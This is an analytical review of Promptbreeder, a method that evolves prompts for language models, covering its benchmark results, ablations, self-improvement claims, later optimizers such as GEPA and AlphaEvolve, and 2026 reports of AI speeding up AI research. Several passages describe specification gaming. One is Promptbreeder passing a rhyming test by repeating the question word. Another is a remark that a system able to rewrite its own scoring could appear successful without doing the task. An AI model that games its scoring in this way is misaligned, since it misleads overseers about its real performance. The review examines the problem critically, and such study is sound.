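Promptbreeder produced much more sensible prompts for ETHOS, a collection of online comments that the model had to classify as hate speech or not. The two long prompts it evolved define hate speech, list things to look for, and tell the model to consider the target, the speaker's intent and whether the comment might be satire. They scored 89%, compared with 80% for a one-sentence instruction. Here the content of the prompts plausibly helped, because people disagree about what counts as hate speech and the prompts supply a definition. But Fernando and colleagues compared them only with that short instruction, so a handwritten prompt that included a definition might have done as well.

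The researchers also tested few-shot Promptbreeder on 24 small language tasks from the APE experiments, such as making nouns plural, translating words and finding antonyms. The main text of the 2024 version reports 21 wins over few-shot APE, but the table shows 10 wins, 11 ties and 3 losses. Some of the ties are at 100%, where no improvement was possible. Two of the losses were large. Promptbreeder scored 7% to APE's 70% on rewriting sentences more formally, and 0% to APE's 32% on finding what several things have in common. The APE scores came from text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, so this comparison again doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

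One of Promptbreeder's largest gains seems to come from a loophole in the scoring. On the rhyming task, it scored 100%, compared with 61% for few-shot APE. In all three worked answers printed for the best unit, the model repeats the word from the question, giving "night" for "night" and "pea" for "pea". Promptbreeder keeps only worked answers marked correct, so the scoring program must have accepted these. Selection based only on a score rewards such loopholes as much as it rewards good instructions.

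Two runs on GSM8K with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tested whether the method works with another model. The evolved prompts scored 65.5% with one version and 63.9% with a later one, compared with 52.5% and 53% for the chain-of-thought prompt. The gains of 13.0 and 10.9 points are substantial, but the runs had no initialization-only baseline to show how much came from evolution. The prompts contained leftovers from rewriting, with one telling the model to solve the problems "without using any words from the original instructions" and another telling it to give the final answer "as 71" and take breaks as needed.

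### Starting from a bad description

Fernando and colleagues also ran Promptbreeder on GSM8K with problem descriptions unrelated to mathematics. With the description "Write some text", the best initial unit scored 57.5% on the test set. After 2,500 evaluations, the best unit scored 66.6% using the task-prompts "frstpart" and "few it eomt". With the description "Write a poem", accuracy rose from 33.8% to 57.7%.

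Evolution improved the two runs by 9.1 and 23.9 points, which is good evidence that selection helped. But neither run came close to the 83.9% reached with the correct description, so Promptbreeder still depends on the user to describe the task correctly. *CAPO* found a similar weakness in EvoPrompt.

In the "frstpart" result, two strings of misspelled text did as well on GSM8K as "Let's think step by step", at 66.6% and 66.5%. Much of PaLM 2-L's performance on these problems evidently did not depend on the meaning of its instructions.

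### Later tests and newer methods

Later comparisons often leave Promptbreeder out. *CAPO* tests its method against EvoPrompt, OPRO and PromptWizard, a newer system that improves instructions and examples together. *promptolution* (2025), which presents a software library for prompt optimization, compares several methods but not Promptbreeder. The evidence for Promptbreeder's accuracy therefore still comes largely from its own authors.

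*Teach Better or Show Smarter?* (2024) tested methods related to Promptbreeder, comparing improved instructions with better-chosen worked examples on 26 difficult reasoning and language tasks, using a version of PaLM 2. The original instruction without examples averaged 60.3%. The best of four instruction optimizers raised this to 68.1%, while keeping the original instruction and searching for good examples raised it to 72.9%. Doing both reached 77.3%. The larger gain from examples is consistent with Promptbreeder's few-shot runs, in which the worked answers mattered more than the prompts around them.

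Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *GEPA* that instructions alone can do better with newer models. GEPA also evolves prompts, but it uses more of the information from each test. Promptbreeder uses scores and successful attempts but never examines failed ones. GEPA shows a model the current prompt, a few complete attempts, their scores, and any available explanation of what went wrong, such as a program's error message. The model then diagnoses the problem and rewrites the prompt to fix it. If the new prompt does better on the same few questions, GEPA tests it on a larger set and adds it to the pool.

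GEPA also has its own way of keeping the pool varied. It records which prompts score best on each question, removes those that another prompt matches or beats on every question, and chooses parents from the rest, favouring prompts that lead on more questions. In a test on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the system always rewrote the current best prompt. The result supports Fernando and colleagues, who had argued for diversity on similar grounds.

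Across six tasks, GEPA raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0% to 65.2%. A leading earlier optimizer, which chose both instructions and examples, reached 58.7%. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA's runs used between about 1,800 and 7,100 attempts at a task, while a typical Promptbreeder run uses 100,000 attempts at questions. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but finding improvements by reading failures appears to take far fewer attempts than rewriting prompts without knowing what went wrong.

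Such improvements may not reflect better reasoning. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) tested GEPA on DeepSeek V4 Flash with 250 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. The model's accuracy rose from 85.2% with a one-line prompt to 90.8% with GEPA's prompt. The researchers examined all 22 problems whose results changed, 18 for the better and 4 for the worse. In 12 of the 18, the model had previously used up its output limit without giving an answer. In the other 6, it had already found the right value but written it in a form that the scoring program rejected, such as 106 instead of 106°. They found no case in which GEPA had corrected demonstrably wrong reasoning.

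A second model, Qwen3.8-27B, improved from 82.8% to 90.4% on the same problems. Unanswered requests did not explain the difference, but Giummarra and colleagues didn't claim that the model's reasoning had improved. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, GEPA helped neither model. For Qwen it returned the original one-line prompt. A carefully handwritten prompt made both models slightly worse. GEPA also found nothing better in an earlier trial on the same benchmark that began with a hand-tuned prompt. A prompt optimizer can only gain the performance that the starting prompt fails to get from the model, which could also reasonably explain why Promptbreeder tied with the bare description on AddSub.

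Giummarra and colleagues also ran SkillOpt, an optimizer that edits a document of advice for the model. On HotpotQA with Qwen, the advice it selected raised the score by 15.6 points on the questions used for selection but lowered it by 3.2 points on new ones. Selection scores could be misleading in the same way when Promptbreeder chooses a final prompt.

Nobody has published a similar question-by-question analysis of Promptbreeder's 18.4-point gain on GSM8K. Judging by the StrategyQA scores and the cut-off solutions, some of Promptbreeder's gains probably came from finishing answers and formatting them correctly, but it is unknown how much of the GSM8K gain did.

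Current models can still be sensitive to wording. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's objective to search for prompts that hurt performance, and found one that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on 30 competition problems from 76% to 10%. The prompt added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the instructions, and the model ended most responses with the literal placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number. The drop again had more to do with the form of the answers than with the mathematics.

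GSM8K probably no longer separates the leading models. The DeepSeek model in the 2026 study ran in compressed form on a laptop and solved 85.2% of the competition problems with a one-line prompt. PaLM 2-L scored lower on grade-school problems, even with the best prompt Promptbreeder found. Researchers still use GSM8K to compare prompt optimizers on smaller models. *promptolution* tests them on Google's Gemma3-27B, starting each from a single task description, as Promptbreeder does. CAPO outperformed OPRO, EvoPrompt and GEPA in that comparison.

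## In what sense Promptbreeder improves itself

Promptbreeder and OPRO both found better prompts than the ones they started with, though OPRO's request for new instructions never changes. Fernando and colleagues make a larger claim for Promptbreeder, arguing that a prompt is the program a language model runs and that their system has the model rewrite both this program and the instructions for rewriting it. In their account, better rewriting instructions lead to better prompts, and the process should become more effective as models get stronger. They present this as a step towards AI systems that improve themselves without a fixed end point.

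### The program and its rewriter

Prompts act like programs in that changing one can change a model's accuracy by many points. But a prompt can only draw on abilities the weights already provide. Fernando and colleagues accept this in an appendix, where they describe Promptbreeder as a way to extract knowledge the model already has. By that description, the system gets better at using a model that doesn't change.

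Promptbreeder also rewrites its mutation-prompts, but in first-order hyper-mutation, M′ = LLM(H + M), the model does this by following H, the researchers' fixed request to summarize and improve. If a run produces an excellent mutation-prompt, the model can use it to write better task-prompts, but it still follows H when it next rewrites that mutation-prompt. For a mutation-prompt to rewrite itself, as Schmidhuber's weight matrix did, Promptbreeder would need an operator like M′ = LLM(M + M), which it doesn't have.

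Fernando and colleagues use "self-referential" more broadly, for any part of a system that influences itself through a process that depends on its own state. This includes the Lamarckian operator, since prompts shape the model's working out, which shapes later prompts. It even includes the starting prompts, because the model writes them. In a diagram in the paper, though, hyper-mutation is the step that makes the system self-referential. Their finding that removing self-referential operators hurts performance refers to the broader group.

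The Promptbreeder paper also compares hyper-mutation to population-based training, a 2017 method by Fernando, Osindero and others that adjusts settings such as the learning rate while a neural network trains. This comparison suggests a more modest description of Promptbreeder, in which the mutation-prompt is a setting that the system tunes as it runs.

### What hyper-mutation contributed

The 2024 version of the paper reports four ablations on each of the eight main benchmarks. The runs were small, with a population of 10 and 200 evaluations, or 20 generations. One ablation replaced the two hyper-mutation operators with ordinary task-prompt generation, and another did the same for the Lamarckian operator. A third used the plain problem description in place of the varied starting prompts. The fourth gave every unit H as its first mutation-prompt instead of one from the list of 56.

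The table shows how each removal changed the population's mean fitness over the whole run, in percentage points. A negative number means the removal lowered fitness. The last two rows are averages calculated from the others.

| Benchmark | No hyper-mutation | No Lamarckian operator | No varied starting prompts | No varied mutation-prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub | −0.05 | −0.26 | −2.38 | −2.04 |
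| AQuA-RAT | −0.79 | −3.00 | −6.47 | +0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | −1.66 | −2.33 | −13.68 | −2.38 |
| GSM8K | −4.14 | −4.68 | −13.01 | +4.81 |
| MultiArith | −4.36 | −8.12 | −9.92 | +2.13 |
| SingleEq | +1.79 | −1.22 | −5.52 | +0.03 |
| StrategyQA | −16.43 | −7.10 | −11.17 | −12.05 |
| SVAMP | −1.09 | −1.99 | −7.34 | −2.50 |
| Average | −3.34 | −3.59 | −8.69 | −1.48 |
| Average without StrategyQA | −1.47 | −3.09 | −8.33 | +0.04 |

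Fernando and colleagues conclude that removing any of these parts is harmful "under nearly all circumstances". The signs of the differences support this, since 27 of the 32 are negative, including seven of the eight for hyper-mutation. If hyper-mutation made no difference, at least seven of the eight would be negative by chance only about 3.5% of the time, so it probably helped a little.

The size of the effect is less impressive. Removing hyper-mutation lowered scores by 3.3 points on average, but most of that came from StrategyQA, and the average drop on the other seven benchmarks was 1.5 points. PaLM 2-L apparently often gave its StrategyQA answers in the wrong form, so a single lucky rewrite could have raised that score a lot. Removing the varied starting prompts lowered scores on every benchmark, by 8.7 points on average. The paper gives one number for each comparison and no error bars.

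Averaging over the whole run favours the starting prompts, because they help from the first generation, before hyper-mutation has had any effect. Twenty generations may also be too few for better mutation-prompts to improve the results. Mutated copies replace half of the population in each generation, so a unit at the end of the run has roughly ten mutations in its ancestry. With eight or nine operators to draw from, only about one of those ten would be a first-order hyper-mutation. Most surviving mutation-prompts had therefore been rewritten once or twice at most, so improvements had little chance to build on each other. The main experiments used larger populations but typically ran for only 20 to 30 generations, so they have the same limit.

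An ablation in the 2023 version shows a similar pattern. Fernando and colleagues ran Promptbreeder on the ETHOS hate speech comments with the description "Solve the Problem", which gives no hint of the task. The full system scored 81.6%, compared with 64.6% without the Lamarckian operator. This supports the researchers' view that the operator is critical when the description is poor.

The researchers also removed hyper-mutation, the varied mutation-prompts and the varied starting prompts at once, which lowered the score to 68.7%. Restoring hyper-mutation raised it to 70.4%, and restoring the varied mutation-prompts raised it to 73.7%. That leaves 7.9 points for the varied starting prompts, compared with 1.7 for hyper-mutation, although restoring them in a different order could have divided the gains differently. Fernando and colleagues take the results as evidence that the operators work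 best together.

### The mutation-prompts that worked best

For a GSM8K run, Fernando and colleagues also counted how often each operator produced a unit that scored higher than its parent. Zero-order hyper-mutation did so 42% of the time, lineage-based mutation 26% and first-order hyper-mutation 23%. The other operators ranged from 12.7% down to 6.3% for the Lamarckian one. The researchers say this shows that all the operators are important. The comparison that best supports them is between first-order hyper-mutation and direct mutation, which succeeded only 12% of the time, so new mutation-prompts apparently did better than the ones already in use.

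However, these rates are hard to interpret because the scores are noisy. If a parent has just beaten an equally good rival and Promptbreeder copies it unchanged, the copy would still score higher than its parent about 30% of the time on a new batch of 100 questions. A success rate of 23% therefore doesn't show that an operator improves prompts on average, and an operator that changes very little could look better than one that changes more. The Lamarckian operator had the lowest rate, yet removing it lowered the GSM8K score by 4.7 points, slightly more than removing hyper-mutation did.

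Only zero-order hyper-mutation clearly exceeded 30%. It does not use any earlier mutation-prompt, so its success cannot come from improvements that mutation-prompts accumulated during the run. It may work for the same reason as the varied starting prompts, which also draw on the problem description and a random thinking style.

The paper also lists the most successful mutation-prompts "evolved in a self-referential way" during a GSM8K run:

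| Mutation-prompt | Success rate | Closest text by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Please summarise and improve the following instruction | 24.1% | H, the fixed hyper-mutation-prompt |
| Simplify the instruction by breaking it into separate, easily understood sentences (paraphrased) | 17.8% | None |
| Explain the instruction as a good teacher would to a child (paraphrased) | 16.2% | An entry in the starting list, almost word for word |
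| Simplify this instruction as if you are teaching it to a child | 10.0% | Similar entries in the starting list |
| 100 hints | 4.3% | The fixed text for zero-order prompt generation |
| A list of 100 hints | 3.4% | The same fixed text |

The best "evolved" mutation-prompt for GSM8K is thus an instruction that the researchers wrote before evolution began, except for a British spelling. The model may have copied the instruction instead of following it. At most two of the six are new, and neither did as well as the handwritten one. The ablation is consistent with this, since giving every unit H as its first mutation-prompt raised mean fitness on GSM8K by 4.8 points.

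A more direct test would apply mutation-prompts from the end of a run to a fresh set of task-prompts and compare the results with those from the handwritten list. That would show whether the system had become better at improving prompts. Fernando and colleagues report no such test, so their claim that better rewriting instructions drive the gains has only weak support.

### What stays fixed

Four important parts of Promptbreeder never change during a run: the model's weights, the hyper-mutation prompt H, the fitness measure, and the prompting structure, in which one task-prompt always follows the other.

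Fernando and colleagues acknowledge that Promptbreeder adapts the content of prompts but not "the prompting algorithm itself", and that it invents new ways to produce mutants but not to evaluate them. They suggest that later systems could apply prompts only under certain conditions, let the model judge a whole chain of thought, or evolve prompts for models that compete in debates.

One advantage of a fixed fitness measure is that it ties evolution to correct answers that the model cannot change. Evolution can still exploit a flaw in the scoring, as it did in the rhyming task. A system that could also rewrite its own scoring would have more ways to appear successful without doing the task.

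These fixed parts separate Promptbreeder from recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement makes an AI system better at producing the next one. A task-prompt that helps PaLM 2-L solve word problems does not help it write prompts. Better mutation-prompts could, but the same model still produces them by following the same instruction. A run can therefore keep finding better prompts without finding them any faster.

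The paper's impact statement says the work has many potential societal consequences, but that these apply to language models in general "and are not addressed here". This is reasonable for a tool that writes prompts for arithmetic questions, but less satisfying in a paper whose conclusion anticipates increasingly open-ended systems that improve themselves.

### Whether stronger models would help

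Fernando and colleagues expect Promptbreeder to keep scaling with larger and more capable models, as chain-of-thought prompting did. They also think it needs a model with some minimum ability, and they leave smaller models such as Llama 2 to future research. Their experiments with PaLM 2-L and two versions of GPT-3.5 show that it works with more than one model, but not that its gains grow with model strength.

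A stronger model should be better at rewriting prompts, but its performance may also depend less on them. For example, GEPA returned the original one-line prompt for Qwen on HotpotQA.

Two other Google DeepMind systems, which use language models to evolve computer programs, suggest that the benefit of a stronger model depends on the system's design. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare their system with the earlier FunSearch. FunSearch gained nothing from larger models, while AlphaEvolve performs better as its model improves. AlphaEvolve also gives its model much more information, including earlier programs, their scores and the results of running them. Promptbreeder never shows its model scores or failed answers, so a stronger model would have little extra information to use.

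### Systems that change more of themselves

AlphaEvolve removes some of Promptbreeder's restrictions. It evolves code, which can have almost any structure, and it can evolve a search algorithm together with the solutions that the algorithm is meant to improve. Its counterpart to mutation-prompts is an optional step called meta prompt evolution, in which the model generates instructions and context for its own later prompts. AlphaEvolve evolves these in a separate database.

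AlphaEvolve's users still have to supply a program that grades each solution, though a model can also grade qualities that are hard to define in code, such as simplicity. With this setup, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in 56 years.

Some systems built on AlphaEvolve leave out the part that most resembles Promptbreeder, the evolution of instructions. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) reports that neither its own system nor OpenEvolve, whose default settings it uses, includes this feature. That may have more to do with the effort involved than with any finding that the feature is useless. The paper also stresses that people must design scoring programs carefully so that models cannot exploit loopholes.

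AlphaEvolve's results also affect the model's weights, though indirectly. According to Google Cloud, it made an important piece of code in Gemini's architecture 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, it helped train successors to the model it uses. Promptbreeder does nothing to help train its model's successors. But a 1% saving is small, and speeding up the same code again would probably save less each time.

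Letting the structure change can matter a great deal. Yoo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems*, describe CoCoEvolve, which can change an AI agent's tools and planning instructions as well as its prompts. On 125 hard questions about payment data from the DABStep benchmark, which CoCoEvolve had not used during optimization, its agent scored 92.8% and GEPA's scored 30.4%.

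In one example, changing the instructions was not enough. GEPA left the agent with a tool that calculated one fee at a time. The agent called it for each of 26 transactions and added the results itself, getting 19.51 instead of 19.36. CoCoEvolve gave its agent a program that calculates the fees together.

This supports Fernando and colleagues' view that a fixed prompting structure is a serious limitation. But CoCoEvolve differed in more than structure, because the coding agent that makes its changes can also run experiments and look up what happened earlier in the search. CoCoEvolve improves the payment agent without changing the coding agent.

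### Self-improvement at AI companies

By late 2026, AI companies were describing a much larger process than Promptbreeder's as recursive self-improvement. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called it a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) explains that AI systems help researchers design new models, generate training data, adjust settings and fix errors. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

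The figures from Google's safety report also show that people are still closely involved. AI writes more than 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes need repeated human guidance or contributions, The News International reports.

This work differs from Promptbreeder mainly in that it produces models with new weights. Those models can then help build their successors, so an improvement in one can speed up work on the next.

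The research organization METR tried to measure such a speed-up in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the figures. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers.

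METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounded, a simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends on each gain in speed producing further gains, which the Promptbreeder experiments never measured.
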